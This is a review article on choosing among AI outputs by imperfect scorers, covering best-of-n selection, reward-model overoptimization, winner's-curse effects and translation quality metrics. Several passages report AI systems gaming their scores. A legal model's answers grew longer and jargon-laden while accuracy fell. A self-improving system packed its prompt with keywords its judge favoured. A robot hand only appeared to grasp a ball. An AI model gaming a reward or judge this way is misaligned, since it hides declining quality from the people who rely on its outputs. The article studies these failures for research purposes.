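Suppose half of all answers are right, and each answer's score is its true value (1 if right, 0 if wrong) plus a random error. An answer that scores 6 is then either right with an error of 5 or wrong with an error of 6. Normal errors become rarer at an accelerating rate as they grow. An error of 6 is about 245 times as rare as an error of 5, so an answer that scores 6 is almost certainly right. Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate, by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit, so a high score is some evidence that an answer is right, but an even higher score is no stronger evidence. Student's t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal one but has much heavier tails, and its errors become rarer more and more slowly as they grow. An error of 6 is about half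 as common as an error of 5, but an error of 101 is nearly as common as an error of 100. An answer that scores 101 is therefore right about as often as a random answer.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general:

- With normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the maximum as candidates are added.
- With Laplace errors, it rises and levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum.
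- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of all outputs, as if the choice were random.

With normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising as outputs are added, but it can rise very slowly. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality, going from 100 outputs to 10,000 raised it only from 1.77 to 2.72. With heavy-tailed errors, adding candidates usually improves the result up to a point and then makes it worse. In the example of right and wrong answers with t-distributed errors, the best number of candidates is 11. With 5 degrees of freedom instead of 3, which makes the tails somewhat lighter, it is between 22 and 24.

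Earlier work had identified heavy tails as the danger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined them mainly in systems trained to score well on a reward model. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, but the paper showed that this penalty doesn't solve the problem if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Gui, Shao and colleagues also tested the theory in simulations with up to 512 candidates. In the main set, quality never clearly declined with normal or Laplace errors, but it always did with the four heaviest-tailed distributions. A closer match between score and quality only delayed and reduced the decline. For the heaviest tails, quality peaked at 12 candidates when the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, and at 32 when it was 0.95. With the lightest-tailed t distribution (30 degrees of freedom),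 quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

### When bad outputs have the largest errors

So far, we have assumed that the scorer makes the same kinds of error on good and bad outputs. In practice, its errors may vary more on bad outputs, for example because its training data contained few strange answers. The top-scored output can then be worse than one chosen at random, even if all the errors are normally distributed.

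Suppose half of all answers are right. Right answers have an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer does fairly well, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. But the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, so wrong answers dominate the highest scores. Of the answers that score 3, 79% are right, but this falls to 34% at a score of 5 and 6% at a score of 6. With 1,000 candidates, the winner scores above 5 about 98% of the time, so it is usually wrong, whereas a random choice would be right half the time.

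According to Gui, Shao and colleagues' theorem, as the number of candidates grows, the quality of the best-scored output approaches the level at which the scorer's errors vary most. Adding candidates can therefore lead towards either the worst or the best outputs, depending on which have the most variable errors.

Their simulations included six settings in which errors were largest on bad outputs, and quality clearly declined in four of them. In one of the four, the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality peaked at 32 candidates and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations by 512. In the worst setting, quality peaked at just 4 candidates and then fell below that of a randomly chosen output.

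### Why ordinary tests can miss the problem

A developer who tests a scorer on 1,000 random outputs sees only about ten from the top 1% of scores. The two imaginary scorers in the earlier table would look almost the same in such a test, with an AUROC of 0.83 for the sound one and 0.81 for the flawed one. But when choosing from 100 candidates, the sound scorer picks a right answer 99% of the time and the flawed one 36%.

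A perfectly calibrated scorer can have this problem too. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems it receives. On those, 90% of its answers are right and get a score of 90%, and the rest are wrong and get a score of 0. On the other half, every answer is wrong, but one in ten gets a score of 90% by mistake. Across all single answers, those scored 90% are right exactly 90% of the time, and those scored 0 are never right.

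Now the model writes 50 answers to each problem, and a gate takes the highest-scored one. On an unsolvable problem, there is over a 99% chance that at least one of the 50 gets a score of 90%. Nearly every problem therefore yields an answer with that score, and only half of those answers are right. Going from one answer per problem to 50 would raise the error rate of an exception-review gate with a 90% threshold from 10% to about 50%. The scorer hasn't changed, but the calibration test used single answers, and the gate now receives the highest-scored of 50.

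Testing the whole best-of-n procedure is better, but it can't show whether quality will keep rising with more candidates than the developer tried. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, the quality of their winners from N candidates differs by at most Nδ times the range of quality. With 100 candidates, a flaw in the top 1 in 100,000 outputs can therefore change the share of right answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. With a million candidates, nearly every winner would come from the flawed region.

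Ordinary tests still have some value. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined real reward models and found that a model's overall ranking accuracy predicted where best-of-n would fail about as well as a test of only its top-scored outputs did. The theory shows that a scorer can pass an average test and still fail on the outputs it scores highest, but not how often this happens.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes the same weakness in research on using data to make decisions, such as which patients to treat or which customers to offer a discount. Researchers typically train a model on past decisions, use it to find a better way of deciding, and then use a model to predict how much results would improve. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from the past decade in *Management Science* that reported such improvements,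 and all but two relied on this kind of prediction.

Many of the papers gave reasons for trusting their predictions. For instance, the model was accurate and well calibrated on held-out data, or the researchers had used one half of the data to choose the decisions and the other half to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues show that the estimated improvement can still be badly wrong. Held-out data reflects the old decisions, while the new rule makes different ones and favours those for which the model's predictions are too high. Splitting the data removes the effect of chance errors, since these differ between the halves, but not the effect of systematic errors, which two similar models may share.

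They demonstrated this by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulated data so that no assignment method could do better than chance. Yet the usual evaluation predicted that employment would rise by about 60%. Published studies of refugee assignment had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false. After seeing the critique, one of the research teams produced new estimates that don't depend on a predictive model.

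A developer who picks outputs with one scorer and checks them with another has the same problem if the two scorers share errors. In the example with 100 normally distributed outputs, the winner has an average score of 3.55 and an average true quality of 1.77. If a second scorer has equally large but independent errors, its scores for the winners will average 1.77, which is correct. But if half of the variance in each scorer's errors comes from a shared bias, the second scorer's average will be 2.66, or 0.89 too high. To measure the winners' true quality, someone has to check the winners themselves by a method that doesn't share the scorers' errors.

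## How much quality is lost to this in experiments?

To measure how much quality is lost by selecting on a flawed score, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of outputs. Having people judge them all would cost too much, so most experiments either use a large model in place of people or set tasks with answers that a program can check. The results range from no loss to the loss of most of a system's accuracy.

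### A large model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a design that later studies have copied. It treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as true quality. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used a small model's score to pick the best of n answers and recorded that answer's gold score. Gold scores were so easy to obtain that n could be as large as 60,000.

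As n grew, the small model's score for the winner kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the gold scores well:

average gain in gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the winners differ from ordinary answers. It grows slowly, from 1.2 when n is 10 to 2.4 when n is 1,000 and 3.2 when n is 60,000. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. A higher α means selection helps more at first, and a higher β means scoring errors offset the gain sooner.

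The gain peaks when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is twice as large. If quality peaks at n = 10, for example, the highest-scoring of about 740 answers is no better than one picked at random. If it peaks at n = 100, this happens at about n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000 and only then tried 60,000, so the larger experiment tested the formula.

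Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better winners. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. A larger language model wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but the small reward model overrated both language models' winners by about the same amount.

Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on unfamiliar answers, since normally distributed errors alone can't make quality fall, as the last section explained. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. Strict selection then favours answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them.

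### How much more data helps

A developer can't change how good the gold model is, but can buy more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much this should help. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a reward model learns from M comparisons. These involve at most 2M different answers, and the data reveals nothing about any others. The reward model therefore can't do better than pick the best of 2M answers, which is about σ√(2 log 2M) better than average when M is large. A limit on selection pressure, K, caps the gain in a similar way, at σ√(2K). Together,

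gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, which is roughly log n − 1 for best-of-n. p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given question. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain of this form, but with √M in place of M inside the logarithm.

The returns on data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and then doubling the data would add less than 3%. The formula also suggests that n, the number of candidates drawn, should grow with M at a rate somewhere between √M and M. Drawing more candidates than that mostly adds chances for scoring errors.

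To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and they recorded its average gold score at the best n. For the smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The trend persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

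The returns clearly diminish, but the exact formula is uncertain. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest models. The experiment also measured only the effect of data, because n was always set to its best value.

### What a gold model can't show

A gold model can be used to measure how much a small reward model differs from the preferences it was trained to copy, but not how much those preferences differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work, since people sometimes choose answers that only look right. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

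If the gold model scores confident nonsense above a hesitant but true answer, a small model that does the same is counted as correct. Experiments of this kind therefore miss any loss caused by errors the two models share. They are good evidence about the shape of the curves, but weaker evidence about how much quality a person would judge to be lost.

### Tests with checkable answers

Mathematics problems and programming exercises avoid this difficulty because a program can check each answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and following instructions. A language model wrote 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the top-scored eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the full set. It was less accurate in the other six, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises.

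With three of the reward models there, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs was less accurate than picking one at random, by 17.1, 16.5 and 7.6 percentage points. The last of these models, Nemotron-340B, has 340 billion parameters, so large models can have this problem too. A fourth model was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and was 5.9 points less accurate when choosing among 32. No question had more than 32 answers, so the 59 other pairs might still fail with more.

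Gui, Shao and colleagues also had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When they gave the reward models both the question and the answer, as intended, none showed a clear decline in accuracy. When they gave one of them, Tulu-3 8B, only the answer, its accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. The change of format may have caused this drop, rather than the missing question, because accuracy didn't clearly fall when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format.

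Other reward models do much worse on mathematics. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter language model answer questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With an older reward model called OASST, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer but small reward models.

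Sometimes the score is a pass or fail from a set of tests, as when a programmer has a model rewrite a program until it passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, point out that retrying can't remove errors that the tests miss. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, then out of 100 attempts about 10 correct and 9 wrong programs pass, so the first program to pass is right only 53% of the time, however many attempts the programmer allows. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt is more reliable, even without tests.

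Retrying is more dangerous on problems the model can't solve, because every program that passes is wrong. With enough attempts, one will almost always pass, as with the unsolvable problems in the last section.

### Training on the score

A developer can train a model to produce outputs with high scores instead of picking the best of many outputs. Training changes every output the model writes, so a gate that uses the same score may release more of them even if they are getting worse.

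Gao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning. Quality again rose and then fell, following the curve d(α − β log d), where d measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. Reinforcement learning took a much larger d than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline. Quality also peaked higher than with best-of-n, so training is not simply a more harmful form of selection.

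Training on a bad enough score can make a model much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose during training even though it had almost no correlation with accuracy. Of 320 test examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

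Many developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict instead of producing a number. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own judge during training, and Kimi K3 learns from a judge that ranks candidates in a tournament.

The judge that does best on a fixed test can be the wrong one to choose. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to compare short stories. Some reasoned in writing before choosing, and others just named the better story. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing models, which repeatedly wrote two stories and learned to write more like the one the judge preferred.

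According to the gold model, judges that just named a winner trained better writers than reasoning judges did in seven of eight comparisons. The average difference at each writer's peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of head-to-head comparisons. Writers trained by reasoning judges also lost more quality after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one experiment, a judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later, 82.3% accurate version of the same judge.

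This result depends heavily on the gold model, which was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new story pairs. Like the judges that did better, it names a winner without reasoning, and all the judges came from the same Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different large model compare some of the best stories from each kind of writer, it chose the stories from the non-reasoning judges' writers in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference. In one of the winning configurations, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. A human who read more than a few of them would probably have objected, but the gold model compared stories in pairs and rated this writer highly.

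### When a system keeps its own best-scored changes

Some AI systems try to improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. They test each rewrite on a small set of questions and keep it if it scores better than the current version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this with small Qwen models that proposed four rewrites at a time. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the system never used.

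The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites helped, depending on the task and model. With 16 test questions, the winning rewrite's true advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, and luck accounted for the rest. By the end, the system's own score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on separate questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

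Lucky scores mostly overstate quality rather than reduce it. A lucky score may even prevent damage, since later rewrites have to beat it, though it may also block real improvements. Using more test questions improved final accuracy on one task (sorting questions by type) but not on GSM8K. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, such as requiring it to win again on a second set of questions, didn't improve final accuracy overall.

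Hu and Tang recommend testing the first and last versions on fresh questions. With 64 questions, the estimate of progress was right on average, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that learned which keywords its judge favoured and rewrote its prompt so that every explanation began with a paragraph full of them. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories that the developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

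### Is best-of-n unsound?

Theorists disagree about whether these problems justify abandoning best-of-n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that better methods exist. They assume the scorer's average squared error, ε², is small on ordinary answers. Best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as likely to appear, so if the errors are concentrated in rare answers, selection can multiply the average squared error by n. The possible quality loss from this grows as √(nε²).

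A small n limits these errors but may leave no good answer to choose from. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, quality falls by about ε^(2/3) even with the best n, but only by about ε with a more careful selection rule. If quality ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.001, those losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion using different measures. (Block is an author of both papers.) They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and the scorer's error by how many pairs it ranks wrongly. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor.

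The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare answers with extreme values, and the win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse an answer is. A scorer that picks a slightly better answer 99 times and a disastrous one once has a win rate of 99%, though its average quality may be terrible. Average quality seems the better measure for a gate that selects medical reports, where some errors are far more serious than others. The choice of measure makes little difference for proofs that are either right or wrong, and both analyses support best-of-n if n is well chosen.

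Neither analysis shows that a large n is safe. Sriraman and Block's upper limit on the loss also grows with n, and Huang and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to tell at what n the decline begins, especially for an individual question.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a cap on n, the number of answers the system chooses from. Gui, Shao and colleagues chose a cap for each pair of task and reward model using half of the questions, then tested it on the other half. They applied it only where the top-scored answers were less accurate than average. This raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six problematic pairs and by 0.85 points across all 65, compared with always choosing the top-scored of 32 answers. The method needs questions with known answers, and a cap that works on average may be wrong for a particular question.

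Softer selection sometimes picks a high-scored answer other than the top one. Sriraman and Block suggest drawing many answers and picking one at random from a top share, such as the top 5%. With the flawed scorer from the last section, whose top 1% of answers are all wrong, picking the highest-scored of 500 answers gives a right answer 0.6% of the time, while picking at random from the top 5% gives one about 78% of the time. With the sound scorer, the same change lowers the rate only from 99.8% to about 97%. The rule would still fail if the flaw covered the whole top 5%.

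Huang and colleagues' more complicated rule discards answers below a certain score and chooses among the rest with probabilities that depend on how far each score is above that level. The developer has to choose how strongly the rule favours high scores, but can then increase n without quality falling below a guaranteed level. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off with this rule but fell with best-of-n. However, according to Sriraman and Block, best-of-n with the right n mostly did better in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Softer selection therefore mainly protects against setting n too high. In Gui, Shao and colleagues' tests, a different soft rule gained 9.2 points on the problem pairs, the same as the cap.

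A developer can also combine several reward models in an ensemble and use their average or lowest score. This works best if the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example with 100 outputs and equally variable quality and error, the output chosen by one scorer had an average quality of 1.77. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise this to 2.24, but only to 1.97 if half of each scorer's error variance were shared. Even an unlimited number of scorers with that shared error would raise it only to 2.05. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that real ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because their members made similar errors.

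Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the grounds that the reward model is less reliable on them. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. The network's predictions tend to be poor for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score. They also tried the penalty alone, which amounts to picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score.

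| Accuracy | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, including the two that the small network wasn't trained for. But on those two, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model, so the reward model was making the choice worse. The method may have succeeded partly because this reward model was so weak. Favouring typical answers is also a drawback for shortlisting, where the most valuable output may be unusual, such as a proof that uses a new idea.

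Remedies for training are less settled. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping the training early. Raychev and colleagues got better stories by weakening a similar constraint, at least over a fairly short training run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization either, and may have made it worse.

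Collecting new human judgements during training should help more, because the reward model then learns from the kinds of answer the trained model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise final quality by βd log k. They didn't test this, and the estimate assumes each new reward model is as good as the first. The gain would come from fewer errors on unfamiliar answers, but random scoring errors would still make the chosen outputs look better than they are.

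## Do quality metrics that need no reference answer hold up when outputs are chosen by them?

The experiments in the last section mostly used a large model or a checking program in place of people. Research on translation gives more direct evidence, because people have marked the errors in translations selected using automatic metrics. Many of these metrics don't need a professional's reference translation, which makes them practical because companies use machine translation on text that hasn't already been translated.

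### How a metric learns from ratings

Translation researchers call no-reference scoring "quality estimation", and CometKiwi is a well-known family of models for it. Its developers took a neural network already trained on text in many languages and trained it further to predict people's ratings of translations, given the source sentences and their translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest for translation metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The 2022 version of CometKiwi was trained largely on translations entered at WMT between 2017 and 2019, when translation systems were much weaker.

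A translation company can use such scores for exception review, in which human editors read only the low-scoring segments (sentences or short paragraphs). According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), the 2026 contest asked entrants to label segments as error-free. Exception review requires nearly the same decision.

A metric trained on ratings can learn what good translations usually look like without learning to check whether a particular translation is good. Suppose the ratings cover 500 translations from a weak system, of which 20% are fluent and 30% are accurate, and 500 from a strong system, of which 90% are fluent and 90% are accurate. Suppose also that fluency and accuracy are unrelated within each system's translations.

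A metric that measures only fluency would appear to measure accuracy here, because fluency mostly indicates which system wrote the translation. Of the fluent translations, 79% are accurate, compared with 37% of the others. But when the strong system writes 128 versions of one sentence, the version the metric scores highest is accurate 90% of the time, the same as one picked at random.

A metric can agree well with people on ordinary outputs and still be useless for choosing among one system's candidates. To test whether it is useful for this, researchers need people to judge the outputs it chose.

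Sentinel-cand, a metric in the 2025 contest, scores a translation without using the source text or a reference, so it can't check accuracy. Its scores still matched human judgments slightly more often than those of the 2022 CometKiwi. Much of CometKiwi's agreement with people could therefore come from how a translation reads.

CometKiwi does use the source, though. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 quality estimation metrics on English sentences that made a person's gender clear, each with one translation in the right gender and one in the wrong gender. Every sentence came in a masculine and a feminine version, so a metric that ignored the source would be wrong at least half the time. The 2022 CometKiwi was wrong 11% of the time.

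### Do references still help?

Lavie and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings in 16 language pairs, using about 20 translation systems for each. Fourteen of the pairs had references. The table shows how often some of the metrics agreed with people about which of two systems was better, and about which of two translations of the same text was better. (The figures for systems also take account of how certain each difference was, and guessing would give about 0.5.)

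| Metric | Uses a reference? | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF, which counts shared letter sequences | Yes | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Sentinel-cand | No | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| TASER, which uses a reasoning model | Yes | 0.85 | 0.55 |
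| TASER | No | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.85 | 0.49 |

References did help. The fairest comparison is between the versions of MetricX-25 and TASER with and without a reference, and for each metric the version with a reference did better on both measures. The last column matters more for a gate, since a gate accepts or rejects single outputs. YiSi-1, a reference-based metric from 2019, had the best result in the contest in that column, and chrF, from 2015, did nearly as well. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that such simple metrics did so well, and suggest that harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages may partly explain it.

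A poor reference can mislead a metric. In three language pairs, including English to Russian, human raters ranked the reference around the middle of the translation systems. In those pairs, chrF's agreement with human judgments of the systems was 0.15 lower than in the pairs where the reference ranked first. For ten language-model graders that used no references, agreement was 0.11 to 0.20 higher in the three pairs. Some of that gain may have come from the languages, because the pairs with good references included Estonian and Icelandic, which small models tend to know less well.

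Metrics also missed some disastrous translations. Some systems wrote Serbian in the wrong script, or standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. These systems still reached the human evaluation because the automatic filter that selected systems for it had found no major problem.

Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could find translations that a person had rated below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of bad translations a metric finds with the share of the translations it flags that are bad. For English to Serbian, CometKiwi scored 55% and a second human annotator scored 86%. The comparison gives CometKiwi an advantage, because the researchers used the human ratings to choose its threshold.

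### When the metric makes the choice

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write 128 candidate translations of each segment, then used different metrics to pick one. With a metric that needs no reference, they took the candidate with the highest score. With a metric that needs one, they used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which compares each candidate with all the others and picks the one with the best average score. The other candidates stand in for the missing reference, so a translation with an error that many of them share can be chosen.

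The baseline was the single translation that Gemini produces by always taking the most likely next token. People marked the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

Choosing translations by the largest 2023 version of CometKiwi raised the average CometKiwi score from 76.8 to 85.5, as expected. The score on XCOMET-XXL, a related metric, also rose, from 82.3 to 86.6, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 51.7. Human raters saw no general improvement from choosing by any single metric. In a few cases they found the chosen translations significantly worse than the ordinary ones, for example when a no-reference version of MetricX chose translations from English into Malayalam.

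The results for CometKiwi are especially poor. Kovacs and colleagues break down the German and English translations by type of text, such as news, product reviews and manuals. In all seven categories, the translations CometKiwi chose had more serious or more numerous errors than the ordinary ones. Some differences were small, but on English-to-German news the average error penalty nearly doubled, from 1.95 to 3.74.

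Accuracy suffered most. In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers "not yet". Two of the metrics chose a translation in which the seller says the item is out of stock. That translation reads well, and XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score.

Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency and style. Modern language models already write fluently, so there is less to gain, and the metric's mistakes may now outweigh any improvement.

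The chosen translations also provide the harder of the two tests, agreement with people on outputs that metrics liked. On these, the rank correlation between CometKiwi and the human raters ranged from 0.08 for English to German to 0.26 for Chinese to English. Ignoring ties, this means that CometKiwi put about 54–63% of pairs in the right order. XCOMET-XXL did little better even with a professional reference, at 0.07 to 0.28. (The references may not have been very good, since the raters found more errors in them than in Gemini's ordinary translations in all six language pairs.)

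The study used one older model, and only one person rated each translation, but the 2025 contest gave similar evidence. Some translation systems in the contest had used automatic metrics in training. When Lavie and colleagues left out every system that might have done so, the agreement on systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for COMET-22 and from 0.68 to 0.75 for the no-reference MetricX-25. It rose only slightly for CometKiwi, from 0.53 to 0.55, and barely changed for chrF and GPT-4.1, which developers rarely train against.

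Sentinel-cand improved the most, from 0.57 to 0.68. Its only input is the translation, so training on metrics had probably made some systems' translations look better than they were. The comparison is imperfect because leaving out systems also changes which ones the metrics have to distinguish.

### Masculine and feminine translations

A metric can also score one kind of valid output higher than another. The English word "academic" can refer to a man or a woman, but an Italian translation usually has to be masculine or feminine. Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 metrics on English sentences that left the gender open, each with a masculine and a feminine translation by professionals. The two translations differed only in the gendered words, so a fair metric should score them the same. Most of the metrics gave the masculine version a higher score in every language tested, and most also penalized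 gender-neutral wording.

At a cut-off of 0.8, which developers often use to filter training data, CometKiwi's largest 2023 version rejected 25% of the masculine Italian translations and 37% of the feminine ones, although all of them were valid. Shortlisting would therefore lose more of the feminine translations, and in exception review, editors would spend more time on correct sentences about women than on those about men.

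Extra information made the metrics more accurate overall but less fair. When only the previous sentence revealed the person's gender, the 2022 CometKiwi scored the wrong version higher 28% of the time. Translating that sentence into the target language as well cut the error rate to 19%, but errors about women went from slightly less common than errors about men to almost seven times as common.

Choosing the best of 50 translations by CometKiwi had only a small effect on gender balance. Ordinary translation scored −45.7 on a scale where 0 is an even balance and negative numbers mean more masculine forms. Selecting with the 2022 CometKiwi gave −46.8, and selecting with the 2023 version gave −43.5, so most of the imbalance came from the translation model. Zaranis and colleagues also report that this selection improved quality, but given Kovacs and colleagues' results, their evidence is weak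 because they measured quality with COMET-22, which learned from the same ratings as the 2022 CometKiwi.

### Language models as graders

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to grade an output. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.1 was among the best metrics at comparing whole systems, but on single translations it was no better than Sentinel-cand. Averaging over many segments cancels much of the error in individual grades, but a gate can't use averaging to decide on a single output.

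Coarse scores are part of the problem. In the gender tests, language models mostly gave scores of 85, 90, 95 or 100. When the previous sentence revealed the person's gender, GPT-4o gave the right and the wrong translation the same score 38% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so 85% of the time.

Comparing outputs directly avoids some of these ties. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidates two at a time and kept the one with the most votes. On test data from the 2025 translation contest, this worked much better than scoring each candidate alone.

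Kim and colleagues' grader, built on a small version of GPT-4.1, ranked Wu and colleagues' system fourth among that year's machine translation systems. This ranking can't confirm that the translations are good, because language models both chose and graded them and may favor the same kinds of translation.

Kim and colleagues' grader lists errors instead of giving an overall impression. One pass checks the translation alone for bad grammar and style, another compares it with the source, and a third checks that names and terms stay the same throughout a document. A segment is labeled error-free if no pass finds an error. The third pass changed the scores of 10% of segments but the error-free label of only 0.7%. Kim and colleagues think the model tracks names poorly over long documents.

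The grader ranked human translations differently depending on how people made them. Machine translations that a person corrected ranked first or second in every language pair, while translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13, below many of the machine systems. In Czech to German, the corrected version ranked first and the version written from scratch ranked fifteenth.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the corrected translations may be more polished, or that the grader may give higher scores to translations that follow the source's structure closely, as machine translations tend to. Their study had no human ratings to decide between these explanations. The raters in Kovacs and colleagues' study also found more errors in professional translations than in Gemini's, so the low ranks may be partly deserved. But if the grader does reward closeness to the source's structure,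 using it to shortlist translations would discard good ones for being too free.

Graders of this kind don't have to be large. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human judgments of systems more closely than older neural metrics did. The official report on the 2026 metrics contest, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

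Essays, stories and advice are harder to grade than translations. A grader can compare a translation with its source, but a prompt such as "write a short story" has thousands of good answers and gives little basis for ranking them. The grader may then rely even more on surface features common in good writing. It may also miss faults that appear only across many outputs, such as the repeated opening line in the last section's story-writing experiment.

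### Pictures, video and speech

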